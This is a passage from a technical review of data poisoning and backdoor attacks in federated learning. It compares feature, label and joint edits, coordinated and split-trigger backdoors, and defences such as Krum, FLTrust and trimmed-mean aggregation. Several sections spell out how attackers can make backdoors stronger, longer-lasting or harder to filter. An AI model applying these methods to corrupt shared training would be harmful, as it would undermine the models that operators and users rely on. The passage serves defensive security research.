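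A comparison between feature-only and joint attacks can depend on whether both must alter the same samples or only the same number of samples. In the threshold example with inputs moved to +3, the feature edit altered class-0 samples and the joint edit altered class-1 samples. If the feature attacker had to use those same class-1 samples, moving them to +3 would raise the mean of class 1 and shift the threshold by only 0.1, so the joint edit's shift of 0.182 would then be larger. A study should report both comparisons, because using identical samples isolates the effect of each change, while letting each attacker choose its best samples gives a better idea of the threat.

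A fifth run could apply the feature edits and label edits to different samples. If it did as much damage as the joint edit, the joint edit's advantage would come from using both methods rather than from combining them on the same sample. A backdoor attack should fail almost completely in this run, because the samples with the trigger would no longer have false labels.

### Damage and visibility

Falsifying labels as well can reduce how much an attacker has to change the inputs. In the threshold example, moving 10 percent of the class by 0.5 and changing those samples' labels shifts the threshold by 0.114. To match this with true labels, the attacker would have to move the same number of samples by 2.3, or move 45 percent of the class by 0.5. In Razmi and Xiong's attacks, features similarly changed more drastically when the labels stayed true.

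Their detector checks for both kinds of change, using a classifier and an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and tries to reconstruct it. Altered images are harder to reconstruct, while images with false labels have a high classification loss. Label flipping therefore raised only the classification loss, but the joint edit raised the reconstruction error as well. The joint edit thus leaves smaller traces in the features but adds a trace in the labels.

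An attacker may accept less damage in order to stay hidden. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out that a victim who discovers the poison may throw away the whole training set. They argue that it is often better to poison more samples with smaller changes, particularly if many devices share the same weakness and compromising another one takes little effort. They also describe an earlier regression attack that pushes the features to the limits of their range and the response to the opposite extreme from the model's prediction. Changing both in this way makes the attack very strong, but defences that reject extreme values can detect it.

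In federated learning, the server cannot compare an image with its label, but false labels may still be detectable from a client's update. Each label directly affects the gradient of the last layer, so an update can reveal which classes a client's labels contain. In a separate privacy experiment, *Federated Art Chase* recovered the complete set of labels from a single client's update. Label flips and joint edits change the mix of labels, but feature edits do not. A server could look for an implausible mix, though honest clients often have unusual ones. The experiment covered only a single plain gradient step, and label recovery became unreliable once the server saw only the average of several clients' updates.

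*PoiCGAN* claims that its joint edit makes malicious models harder to distinguish from honest ones. It reduces the models to two dimensions and measures the distance between the average malicious model and the average honest one. On the power-line images, this distance was about a sixth of the distance for the rival attacks. Such a small distance is surprising because the malicious clients train on a single label, which would normally pull their models strongly toward that label. If these clients had fewer images than honest clients, they would have taken fewer training steps, which alone would have kept their models closer to the shared model. The reduction to two dimensions can also hide differences that a server could detect in the full update.

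The attack held up better against defences than the rival attacks. Under FLAME, which combines clustering, clipping and added noise, it succeeded 56.5 percent of the time, while the rivals reached at most 13.0 percent. These rates match 13 and 3 images out of 23, so the difference is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Under Krum, the attack's success rate was 75 percent on the texture images. On the steel images, it was 70 percent under a defence that adapts the learning rate. Accuracy in that case was only 77.3 percent, 17 points below clean training, and an operator might well notice the drop.

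In *Federated Art Chase*, the backdoor was much harder to notice from accuracy than label flipping was. Final accuracy with the backdoor was never more than 0.8 points below the clean run, while label flipping by all ten clients lowered it by 9.7 points, almost exactly the drop expected from losing one of ten classes. But the backdoor was no harder to detect for a server that had its own clean data. With three malicious clients, FLTrust gave the backdoor clients an average trust score of 0.22 and the label flippers 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for honest clients. It cut the success rate of the backdoor from 21.9 to 1.8 percent and of label flipping from 12.6 to 0.8 percent.

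## Coordination across clients

A single malicious client usually has little weight in the shared model, so a coordinated group might be expected to do more damage. But researchers use "coordination" for at least four different things:

- repeated edits, where several clients make the same change to their own data;
- false identities, where one attacker registers many clients;
- divided edits, where each client makes a different part of a larger change;
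- aligned updates, where clients adjust what they send so that their updates work together.

The literature's terms for coordinated attacks overlap. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues use "sybil attack" both for real attackers who join forces and for fictitious clients. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion as one adversary controlling several clients whose poisoned updates the attack needs. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews 19 studies of distributed backdoors. In some, the clients split a trigger between them, while in others they all use the same trigger and coordinate only their updates.

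A feature poisoner can repeat or divide edits across clients, or use false identities. It has to send whatever updates its training produces, so it can't align them directly. It can only choose altered inputs that happen to produce compatible updates.

### Weight, sampling and visibility

The simplest reason to expect more damage from a group is that it has more weight than a single client. In the threshold example with ten equal clients, each client that moves all its class-0 samples to +3 shifts the shared threshold by 0.2, so three clients shift it by 0.6. They don't need to coordinate, since three clients that made the same edit independently would have the same effect.

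False identities give an attacker more total weight if the server weights all clients equally. If FedAvg instead weights clients by their number of samples, an attacker who divides 600 samples among four accounts has the same total weight as before, but one who gives each account a full copy of the data gains weight.

A client that follows the rules can't exaggerate its sample count or enlarge its update, so an attacker who can only poison data needs many clients. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) measured the difference on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants. An attacker who could manipulate updates needed 8 malicious participants to reach 50 percent accuracy on the backdoor task, while one who could only poison data needed 400. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) let honest clients hold correctly labelled samples of the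 inputs under attack, which earlier work had not done. It found that, without defences, the attack's success depended largely on the fraction of malicious clients.

Another possible advantage is that a group of malicious clients takes part in training more regularly than a single one. Suppose the server picks ten of 100 clients at random for each round. A lone malicious client takes part in one round in ten on average, and has a 12 percent chance of missing all of the next 20 rounds, during which honest updates can undo its work. With four malicious clients, at least one takes part in 35 percent of rounds, and the chance that all four miss the next 20 is about 1 in 5,000. This advantage disappears when the clients are a few organisations that all take part in every round.

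Random selection is a much greater obstacle when an attack needs all its malicious clients in the same round. The server would pick all four together only about once in 19,000 rounds. An edit split across clients can therefore succeed under random selection only if the shared model retains each part until the others arrive, or if the parts work separately.

A group may also be less conspicuous than a single attacker. In the threshold example with 50 samples per class, an honest client's own threshold varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. One client that moves 30 percent of its class-0 samples to +3 has a threshold of 0.6, which is six standard deviations from 0. Three clients that each move 10 percent have thresholds of 0.2, which is only two. Both attacks shift the shared threshold by 0.06. The group can still be detected, because among ten honest clients, three or more would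 have thresholds of at least 0.2 only about once in 800 rounds.

Attackers who write their own updates can divide a malicious change among clients more precisely. In the numerical example at the start of this article, one client had to send −9.8 to bring the average to −0.8. If four of the ten clients were malicious, each could send −2.3 to the same effect. Lian and colleagues describe attacks that keep the sum of the malicious updates fixed while shrinking or rotating each one, so that a server checking updates individually detects no extreme values. Model poisoning has this advantage, but it is unclear how much of it a feature poisoner could reproduce through its data.

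### The distributed backdoor attack

The best-known claim about coordination comes from *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the distributed backdoor attack. Four malicious clients each add a different piece of a trigger to some of their training images and give those images a false label. After training, the attacker uses all four pieces together. The paper reports that this attack is more effective, lasts longer and is harder to detect than an attack by one client with the complete trigger.

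Lian and colleagues point out that the comparison changed two things at once. It matched the total number of trigger pixels but set four attackers against one, so the four sent more malicious updates, trained on more poisoned samples and had more weight in the average. An appendix to the DBA paper did compare equal numbers of malicious updates, with a lower share of poisoned samples. The results varied between datasets, and the paper describes the comparison as not entirely fair.

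In the repeated-attack version of the original image experiments, all four attackers were also guaranteed to take part in every attack round. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) considers this unrealistic, because a server that doesn't know which clients are malicious can't reserve places for them. When the server picked clients at random, DBA failed on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced set of ImageNet photographs, even against plain FedAvg. Random selection also reduced the share of malicious clients in each round, so this failure doesn't show whether splitting helps.

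*BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, comes closer to a fair test by giving the attacks equal shares of malicious clients. According to Lian and colleagues, it found the split trigger weaker than the complete one and attributed this to the loss of synchronised participation. But it didn't use the same complete trigger for both attacks.

The original claim has nevertheless become a standard description of the attack. *FedGraM* (2025), a defence paper, states that distributing the backdoor among clients makes it harder to detect than a centralised attack. None of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed compared a split trigger with a complete trigger used by the same attackers.

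### More attackers or a split trigger

Lian and colleagues therefore ran that comparison themselves, as part of 875 training runs. Their main experiment used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 clients whose mix of labels differed. The server picked ten clients per round and averaged their updates with equal weight. The trigger consisted of four short bars in the top-left corner of the image, and every triggered training image received the same false label. Three versions of the attack are central:

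- one client used the complete trigger;
- four clients used the complete trigger;
- four clients used one piece each.

The last two versions had the same malicious clients, number of poisoned samples, number of updates and weight. Runs with the same random seed also shared a data split and client selection. The attack success rate is the share of test images from other classes that the model assigned to the attacker's class after the complete trigger was added.

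The table gives results for random client selection without defences. Each cell gives the success rate (%) after 200 rounds in which malicious clients could take part, then the rate after 100 more rounds with only honest clients. All figures are averages over five seeds. "CNN" is a small convolutional network and "MLP" is a simpler, fully connected one.

| Dataset and network | One client, complete trigger | Four clients, complete trigger | Four clients, one piece each |
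|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 86.7 / 81.6 | 99.3 / 97.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| MNIST, CNN | 41.5 / 18.4 | 92.0 / 67.3 | 36.0 / 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, MLP | 63.9 / 62.3 | 97.8 / 96.1 | 99.4 / 98.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9 / 19.0 | 94.4 / 79.3 | 40.6 / 25.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2 | 87.0 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 / 23.7 | 81.1 / 60.8 | 75.4 / 44.3 |

Adding attackers with the complete trigger raised the success rate in every setting and seed tested. The average increase ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points across settings. The 83.4-point average came from an extra experiment with 14 attackers. With four attackers, the largest average increase was 64.6 points.

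Splitting the trigger had a smaller and less consistent effect. The large losses on the two CNNs are misleading because Lian and colleagues chose the number of passes malicious clients made over their data in each round by testing the complete trigger. Two passes were enough for that trigger but often too few for the pieces. Of two, four and six passes, six worked best for both versions, and with six the split trigger matched or slightly beat the complete one. In the comparisons where both versions were tuned equally, splitting changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

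The clearest explanation of DBA's published advantage comes from an attack modelled on its original one-shot setting, in which the number of malicious updates mattered rather than the number of clients or trigger pieces. The attackers enlarged their updates and sent them in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. After a hundred honest rounds, the split attack's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of one attacker who had sent a single update, which reproduces DBA's result. But four attackers who each used the complete trigger beat that lone attacker by 22.8 points. A single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of the four attackers and was about 7 points ahead of the split attack.

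Dividing the trigger in more elaborate ways helped, but much less than adding attackers. In one experiment, 14 clients used different combinations of the four pieces. On CIFAR-10, success was 1.0 point higher at the end of the attack and 9.1 points higher after the honest rounds than when 14 clients used the complete trigger. Increasing the number of attackers from one to 14 had raised success by 48.7 and 58.2 points, respectively. Overlap between clients' pieces also helped the backdoor last. When four clients each used two neighbouring pieces instead of one, success on CIFAR-10 after the honest rounds rose by 10 to 14 points, to about the same level as with the complete trigger.

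### What the pieces teach the model

The shared model mostly learned several separate triggers, although DBA's description suggests that it assembles the pieces into one. In models trained on pieces, the most effective single piece had a median success rate 86 percent as high as the complete trigger's. In models trained on the complete trigger, the figure was 19 percent. One piece alone was enough to reach 80 percent success in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces, and none of the 60 needed all four.

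Logistic regression produces the same pattern. Suppose each piece has its own feature, which equals 1 when the piece is present. If a clean image has log-odds of −3 for the attacker's class, a probability of 0.05, the trigger must add 6 to the log-odds to reach a probability of 0.95. If every poisoned image carries all four pieces, training can split the 6 evenly across the four weights, giving each 1.5. A single piece then raises the probability only to 0.18. If each poisoned image carries only one piece, every weight has to reach 6, so any piece works alone.

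The attack can survive random client selection because each client effectively plants its own backdoor with the same target class, so the pieces of the trigger don't have to arrive in the same round. An evaluation that tests only the complete trigger would miss most of this behaviour. Of 15 papers that used DBA to test attacks or defences, none reported whether individual pieces worked.

The position of the pieces also mattered. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the compact split trigger's success after the honest rounds was 9.6 points lower than the complete trigger's. It was 3.8 points higher with the bars 8 pixels apart, and 16.6 points higher with one bar in each corner of the image. Moving the bars from the compact layout to the corners raised the split trigger's success by 28.5 points but the complete trigger's by only 2.3.

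The corner version also beat the complete trigger in every seed with VGG-11 on greyscale CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. It didn't help the small CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but Lian and colleagues didn't repeat those runs with longer local training. Moving the pieces to the corners changes both the distance between them and their position in the image, so the cause of the improvement is still unknown.

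Splitting the trigger did not make malicious updates harder to filter. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum accepted 5.2 percent of the malicious updates trained on the complete trigger and 3.6 percent of those trained on pieces of it. FLTrust accepted 63.5 and 58.2 percent, respectively. These runs used the compact layout, so they don't test whether updates trained on corner pieces would be harder to filter.

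The corner layout did make the backdoor harder to remove. Lian and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse, which searches for a pattern that acts as a trigger and then retrains the model to ignore it. The table gives the success rate, in percent, of the complete trigger on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

| Layout and training | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Compact, complete trigger | 87.0 | 20.9 |
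| Compact, one piece per client | 86.4 | 11.7 |
| Corners, complete trigger | 85.7 | 35.4 |
| Corners, one piece per client | 92.7 | 58.4 |

The repair lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points, including in tests with VGG-11. It usually suppressed the individual pieces of the trigger too, and no model still responded strongly to a piece once it had stopped responding to the complete trigger. Two other repairs, fine-tuning and removing inactive parts of the network, left the backdoors in place.

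These results cover image patches with either four or 14 malicious clients, and all runs except the tests of defences used FedAvg. They don't cover triggers that the attacker optimises, or triggers in text or graphs. With only five seeds, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even when all five agree. Lian and colleagues added 365 of the runs, including those with corner pieces, after seeing the main results, and treat them as exploratory. The evidence for the effect of adding attackers is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of layout, because adding attackers had a large effect in every setting.

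### Concentrating or spreading the same poison

In these comparisons, four attackers also had four times as many poisoned samples as one attacker. An attacker with a fixed number of samples has to decide whether to put them all in one client or spread them across several.

With one local step per round and every client taking part, FedAvg matches training on the pooled data, so it makes no difference whether the edits are concentrated in a few clients or spread across all of them. With longer local training, either arrangement can do more damage, depending on the edit. In the earlier regression example, when a fifth of the clients add noise to all their inputs, full local training gives a shared slope of 0.90$\beta$. If every client instead adds noise to a fifth of its inputs, the slope is 0.83$\beta$ however long the clients train, so spreading the noise does more damage. Halving the inputs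 does more damage when the edits are concentrated, with an error of 20 percent under full local training, compared with 6 percent when they are spread.

Lian and colleagues' figures allow a direct comparison for backdoors. In an extra set of runs, four clients each used the complete trigger on a quarter as many samples as the lone attacker, so their combined total was about the same. The success rates below are in percent, measured at the end of the attack and after 100 honest rounds.

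| Dataset and network | All samples in one client | Same number across four clients | Four times as many across four clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2 | 80.6 / 45.0 | 87.0 / 53.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, CNN | 29.9 / 19.0 | 70.8 / 47.3 | 94.4 / 79.3 |

Spreading the same amount of poisoned data over four clients instead of one raised attack success by 28 to 41 points. On CIFAR-10, this accounted for most of the benefit of having four attackers. One client's model probably learns the trigger quickly, after which more triggered samples barely change its update, whereas four clients can each send an update containing the backdoor, even with fewer samples each. But four clients also have four times the weight in the average, and the comparison doesn't control for that.

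*Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (2018) proves that an attacker who corrupts $k$ of $m$ parties and can poison a share $p$ of each one's data can raise the probability of a chosen failure from $q$ to at least about $q^{1-pk/m}$. With ten parties, an attacker could raise a 1 percent chance of failure to at least about 1.6 percent by poisoning either all of one party's data or a tenth of everyone's. Because this figure is a minimum, the two attacks could still differ in practice.

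Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, found a difference when the defence is as good as possible. They consider $n$ clients with $m$ samples each. The attacker controls all the data of $f$ clients, and can also corrupt $b$ samples in each of the others. Up to constant factors, the smallest error that any training method can guarantee is

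$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right)$$

Here $\zeta^2$ bounds how much the honest clients' average gradients differ from one another, and $\sigma^2$ bounds how much the gradients of individual samples vary within a client. The constant $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum.

The first term arises because a malicious client can look like an honest client with unusual data. Suppose ten clients each report one number and the server wants the honest average. Eight report 0 and two report 10. If the two are malicious, the right answer is 0. If two of the eight are malicious, the honest reports are six 0s and two 10s, which average 2.5. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so the best it can do is answer 1.25, which is off by 1.25 either way. The second term arises because a client similarly can't tell a poisoned sample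 from a rare but genuine one.

An attacker who can poison a tenth of all the data could poison a tenth of the clients completely, which gives an error proportional to $0.1\,\zeta^2/\mu$, or a tenth of every client's samples, which gives $0.1\,\sigma^2/\mu$. Fully poisoned clients are therefore more harmful when the differences between honest clients ($\zeta$) are larger than the differences within them ($\sigma$). Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that this is the case in practice, because real clients often have very heterogeneous data. If all honest clients had identical data, $\zeta$ would be zero and partly poisoned clients would do more lasting damage.

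The theorem and the backdoor runs are compatible because they cover different settings. The theorem assumes that the server discards extreme updates and that partly poisoned clients filter their own samples before sending anything. It covers only untargeted attacks, on losses that satisfy certain smoothness and steepness conditions, and allows the attacker to replace samples completely. In Lian and colleagues' comparison, the server accepted every update and the attacker wanted one particular error. An attacker may do better by spreading a backdoor over several clients if the server uses plain averaging, while an attacker who wants to lower accuracy despite a good robust rule may do better by taking over a few clients completely.

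### Exposure and conflicting goals

A group of clients that makes the same edit also leaves a pattern in its updates. False identities are especially easy to detect this way, because an attacker with one dataset may train them all on the same data, which makes their updates look alike. FoolsGold checks for this similarity. Separate compromised clients have their own data, so their updates should be less similar even if they all make the same edit. An attacker can vary the false identities' updates by giving each identity different data or a different edit, but has to avoid weakening the shared effect. Secure aggregation would hide the similarity from the server.

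Independent attackers with different goals can also cancel out each other's effects without knowing it. In the threshold example, if one client moves 10 percent of its class-0 samples from around −1 to +3, and another moves 10 percent of its class-1 samples from around +1 to −3, their thresholds become +0.2 and −0.2, and the average stays at 0.

In *Act in Collusion*, Liu, Man and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem with backdoors. Three malicious clients attacked in different rounds, each trying to plant a different trigger with a different target class. The table gives the success rates in percent when each client trained only on its own backdoor and when it also trained on a few examples of the other two.

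| Dataset | Own backdoor only | With examples of the others |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.3, 100.0, 3.6 | 96.9, 94.5, 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0, 100.0, 0 | 91.2, 95.8, 92.3 |
| GTSRB | 0, 100.0, 0 | 98.7, 99.8, 99.3 |

Without shared examples, only one backdoor worked on each dataset, and the paper describes that backdoor as the most recent one. Clients used 14 poisoned samples in every batch of 64 with or without sharing, so the improvement from sharing didn't come from more poisoned samples. With sharing, each client used eight samples of its own backdoor and three of each of the others.

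Liu and colleagues blame the failures on updates that pull in opposite directions. For the last layer of the network, the cosine similarity between the clients' gradients ranged from −0.04 to −0.17, where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated. This opposition seems too weak to explain a complete failure alone. The attackers also enlarged their updates, so a later attack could overwrite much of what an earlier one had taught the model. A feature poisoner can't enlarge its updates this way, so its goals might interfere less abruptly.

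Here, unlike in the experiments with a split trigger, coordination made a large difference without extra clients or poisoned samples. But the three attackers had to exchange poisoned examples in advance, and coordination helped by preventing a conflict that arose because they had different goals.

### Edits with true labels

Lian and colleagues gave their triggered images false labels, so their attacks changed both features and labels. Extra clients probably help feature poisoning in some form too, because a client's weight and chance of selection don't depend on its labels. The attack on vehicle messages, which left labels unchanged, also succeeded more often as the number of compromised vehicles grew. But extra clients can only strengthen an effect that the edit already has. The moderate noise in Scott and colleagues' experiment, for example, didn't lower accuracy even when eight of the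 ten clients used it.

The size of the benefit is harder to predict. A trigger with a true label initially has a much weaker effect on the model, as explained in the previous section, so one client may need longer to learn it. Four clients with a quarter of the poisoned samples each might then send only weak updates, and spreading the poison would help less than it did in Lian and colleagues' runs.

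The results on splitting are even less certain to transfer. An ordinary feature poisoner has no trigger to reassemble, because the test inputs are unaltered. It could still divide the features among clients, for instance by having one hospital alter the brightness of its scans and another their contrast. Dividing them has no advantage against a simple classifier that relies on class means. Suppose two of ten clients can move all their class-0 samples by 4 units in each of two features. The mean of class 0 moves by 0.8 in each feature if both clients edit both features, but by only 0.4 if each client edits a different one.

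Splitting the edit across clients works as well as having each client make the complete edit if the feasible set limits the total change to a sample. With a limit of 4 units, a client that edits both features can move each by only 2, so two such clients shift the means by 0.4, the same as two clients that split the edit. A deep network could respond differently, as the effect of layout suggests. Testing this would require the same three groups as before (one client with the complete edit, several with the complete edit, and several with one part each), but with true labels and success measured on unedited test inputs.

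## Detecting and limiting feature poisoning

A defender may be able to examine a client's raw inputs, each client's update, the combined update or the finished model. Feature poisoning can leave a trace in each of these, but unusual, unpoisoned data can leave the same trace.

| What the defender examines | Possible trace of feature poisoning | Honest data with the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | values far from the rest of their class, or features that fit another label | images from a different scanner, rare forms of a disease |
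| Individual updates | an unusual direction or length, or several updates that resemble each other | a hospital with unusual patients, or several with the same equipment |
| The aggregate | a shift in the shared model | a round in which the server happened to pick atypical clients |
| The finished model | more errors on one class or on particular inputs | a class with few or difficult training samples |

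### Raw inputs on the client

The simplest check discards samples that lie too far from others with the same label. *De-Pois* (2021) describes a defence that first removes samples outside an estimated feasible set and can then identify poisoned ones by their distance from the centre of their class. In the threshold example, class 0 has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. A filter that discards samples more than three standard deviations from the mean would remove every class-0 sample that the attacker moved to +3, but only 0.3 percent of the unaltered ones.

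But an attacker who knows the limit can stay just inside it. Moving 10 percent of the class-0 samples to +2 shifts the threshold by 0.15 instead of 0.2, so the filter prevents only a quarter of the shift. A stricter limit would discard more honest data. If one hospital's scanner raised every reading by 2, even the three-standard-deviation filter would discard 16 percent of that hospital's class-0 samples.

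A malicious client that controls its own software can also skip the check, run it on clean data or report that everything passed. A trusted execution environment could force the client to run the check, but the attacker could still test edits in advance and use only those that pass.

An honest client whose data source is compromised has good reason to run the check properly, and it has information that nobody else has. A hospital can compare a suspicious scanner with an older one, scan an object of known shape or ask staff when the images began to look different. These steps can distinguish tampering from unusual patients, which distance alone can't do. Relabelling vehicle messages and adversarial training, both described earlier, also help only on clients that run them faithfully.

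*FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) mentions a compromise called DiverseFL. Each client uploads a few representative samples to a protected environment on the server, which uses them to estimate what that client's updates should look like. This could expose a client that makes up its updates instead of computing them by training. However, a feature poisoner can upload samples with the same edits as its training data, and its updates will then match the server's estimate.

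### Individual updates

An altered sample produces the same update as a genuine sample with the same features and label, so the server can check only whether an update is unusual. Defences differ mainly in what they compare the update with.

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal et al., 2025) compares clients with each other. The server converts each client's parameters into a string of letters, which removes small fluctuations, and groups clients whose strings are similar. If it finds more than one group, it divides the clients into two groups and excludes the smaller one. To limit the influence of any remaining attackers, it then sets each parameter to the value around which the clients' values are densest. The first step could easily exclude honest clients with unusual data, such as three hospitals that use the same uncommon scanner.

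*GShield* (2025) builds a baseline of normal gradients from the first phase of training, which it assumes contains no attackers, and later isolates updates that depart from that baseline. If an attacker is present from the start, the baseline includes the attacker's updates. The method may also mistake an honest hospital for an attacker if the hospital buys a new scanner later.

In *FedGuard*, the server gives every client the same small set of clean samples, which the client copies several times and adds to its own training data. The server then compares how confidently the client's model and a reference model classify these samples. A classifier trained on simulated honest and malicious clients uses this comparison to accept or reject the update. A hospital with unusual patients should usually pass because it also trains on the shared samples. Jiang and colleagues report that the method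 outperformed other defences when 90 percent of clients were malicious and used seven kinds of attack in every round.

A client that poisons features might pass the check for the same reason as the unusual hospital. When Fowl and colleagues trained a network on 80 percent adversarial images and 20 percent clean ones, it still classified 88 percent of clean test images correctly. A malicious client's model could likewise learn its altered images and remain confident on the shared ones.

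Recent defence papers often don't test against attacks that change only features. Mármol Campos and colleagues describe clean-label attacks as harder to detect, but they list only label flipping and several ways of manipulating updates for their own evaluation. Kirilenko and colleagues' test with noisy images, described earlier, is an exception.

*PoiCGAN*, whose attack changes both images and labels, shows how a distance-based defence can fail. One such defence, Krum, keeps the client update nearest to its neighbours. On the texture images, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time without a defence and 75 percent under Krum. The success rates in that test are all multiples of 5 percent, which suggests 20 test images, so the difference may be a single image. Krum's guarantee requires more than $2f+2$ clients in a round with $f$ malicious ones. An average round had ten clients, four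 of them malicious, so it was one client short. The malicious clients also trained only on generated images with a single label, so their updates may have been closest together, in which case Krum would have picked one of them.

### What remains under secure aggregation

All of these methods need each client's update, which can expose the client's data. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* explains how an attacker can start with a dummy image, compute its gradient and adjust the image until its gradient matches the one the client sent. One version of this attack worked on batches of 100 images. Updates from early rounds reveal the most. A server could in principle use the same method to look for altered images, but that would defeat the purpose of keeping the data on the clients.

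Secure aggregation prevents this leak, but it also stops the server from comparing clients. In the earlier example, where three of ten clients each moved 10 percent of their class-0 samples, the individual thresholds formed a pattern that would arise by chance about once in 800 rounds. A server that sees only the average, 0.06, has much weaker evidence, because ten honest clients would produce an average at least that high about once in 35 rounds.

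Even that comparison requires the server to know that the correct threshold is 0. If the server estimated the threshold from its own 50 clean samples per class, the estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a shift of 0.06 would be too small to distinguish from estimation error. Adding more clients makes the average more precise but doesn't improve the server's estimate. If the server did notice a shift, it still couldn't tell which clients had caused it.

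The server can also test the finished model on clean data, class by class. This can reveal a broad loss of accuracy, but an attack on one particular image barely changes the results unless the test set contains a very similar image. In *FLIP* (2022), honest clients carry out trigger repair during training, but there is no trigger to find when the attacker does not alter test inputs.

Adding random noise to updates limits the influence of any single client and doesn't require identifying the attacker. However, according to *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, it is hard to find a noise level that weakens poisoning enough without also harming the model's answers on ordinary inputs.

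### The case for robust aggregation

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove in their 2024 paper that a rule designed only for data poisoning can't guarantee a smaller error, up to constant factors, than a rule built to withstand arbitrary updates. As explained earlier, when $f$ of $n$ clients may train on any data they like, no method can guarantee an error below the order of $f\zeta^2/(n\mu)$, where $\zeta$ measures the differences between honest clients and $\mu$ the steepness of the loss. Trimmed mean achieves an error of the same order even if the malicious clients write their own updates, provided each honest client sends a running average of its recent gradients. The averaging smooths out random variation that could hide a malicious update.

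The proof rests on several premises. Fewer than half the clients are malicious, and honest clients' gradients differ by a bounded amount. Each client computes one gradient per round. The loss is smooth and satisfies

$$\|\nabla Q(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(Q(\theta)-Q^*\big)$$

where $Q^*$ is the lowest possible loss. In other words, the gradient can be small only near the minimum, so training can't stall elsewhere. Some non-convex losses satisfy this condition, but deep networks in general need not.

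"Optimal" here refers to how the error grows, not its exact size. With one malicious client among ten, the bound proved for trimmed mean is $3.8\,\zeta^2/\mu$, while the lower bound rules out only errors below about $0.03\,\zeta^2/\mu$, so a better rule could still reduce the error considerably.

The lower bound's most important assumption for feature poisoning is that malicious clients may use any data. The bound relies on poisoned clients that look exactly like honest clients with very different data. An attacker limited to small edits may be unable to imitate such clients, so a method that exploits this limit could do better than the bound.

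### When a plain mean does better

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study such a limited attacker, whose poisoned clients have false labels but true features and follow the training protocol. Plain averaging can then have a smaller error than robust aggregation rules if the clients' data are heterogeneous enough.

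In a one-parameter example, eight honest clients send 0, and a ninth, the only one with images of a certain class, sends +9. The honest average is 1. A tenth client has false labels and sends −1. The plain mean is then 0.8, an error of 0.2. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, which removes the honest +9 along with the −1, and returns 0, an error of 1. If the tenth client could send −91, the plain mean would be −8.2, while trimmed mean would still return 0. The plain mean is the better choice only when something limits how extreme a poisoned update can be.

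Peng and colleagues express that limit as $A$, the largest distance between a poisoned client's gradient and the average honest gradient. A share $\delta$ of poisoned clients can move the plain mean by at most $\delta A$. The corresponding limit for a robust rule is $\rho\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the largest distance between one honest client's gradient and the honest average, and $\rho$ depends on the rule. For any rule, $\rho$ is at least $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ when up to a third of the clients are poisoned, and at least 1 when more are. For trimmed mean, the limit grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches one half. The squares of these limits determine the error that remains after long training. When $A$ is at most on the order of $\xi$, the plain mean's error matches the smallest that any method can guarantee, up to constants.

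The experiments used ten clients, one of them with false labels, and compared the plain mean with trimmed mean and three other robust rules. The split of the data decided the outcome:

- When the researchers divided MNIST evenly, the plain mean was clearly less accurate than the robust rules in softmax regression.
- With moderately uneven data, two of the robust rules did best in softmax regression.
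- When each client held a single class, the plain mean did best, both in softmax regression and in neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the neural networks, trimmed mean failed.

In the last split, which is extreme, the poisoned client held every image of one class, so no rule could have learned that class correctly. Every rule performed worse than training without an attack.

The two theorems are compatible. Farhadkhani and colleagues allow any poisoned data, so $A$ is unlimited, whereas Peng and colleagues allow only false labels. The errors also look different because one paper measures heterogeneity by an average, $\zeta^2$, and the other by a maximum, $\xi$. If a share $\delta$ of honest clients lies at distance $\xi$ from the average and the rest lie close to it, $\zeta^2$ is about $\delta\xi^2$. An error proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$ is then proportional to $\delta^2\xi^2$.

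*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to networks without a server, such as the connected vehicles described earlier. Each participant combines its own model with those of its neighbours. If one of ten participants is poisoned, a participant with two neighbours may be combining three models, one of which is poisoned. A robust rule has to cope with that local share of a third, while the error of a suitably weighted mean depends on the share in the whole network. If honest participants are connected only through a poisoned one, a rule that ignores it also cuts them off from each other.

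### Whether the result extends to altered features

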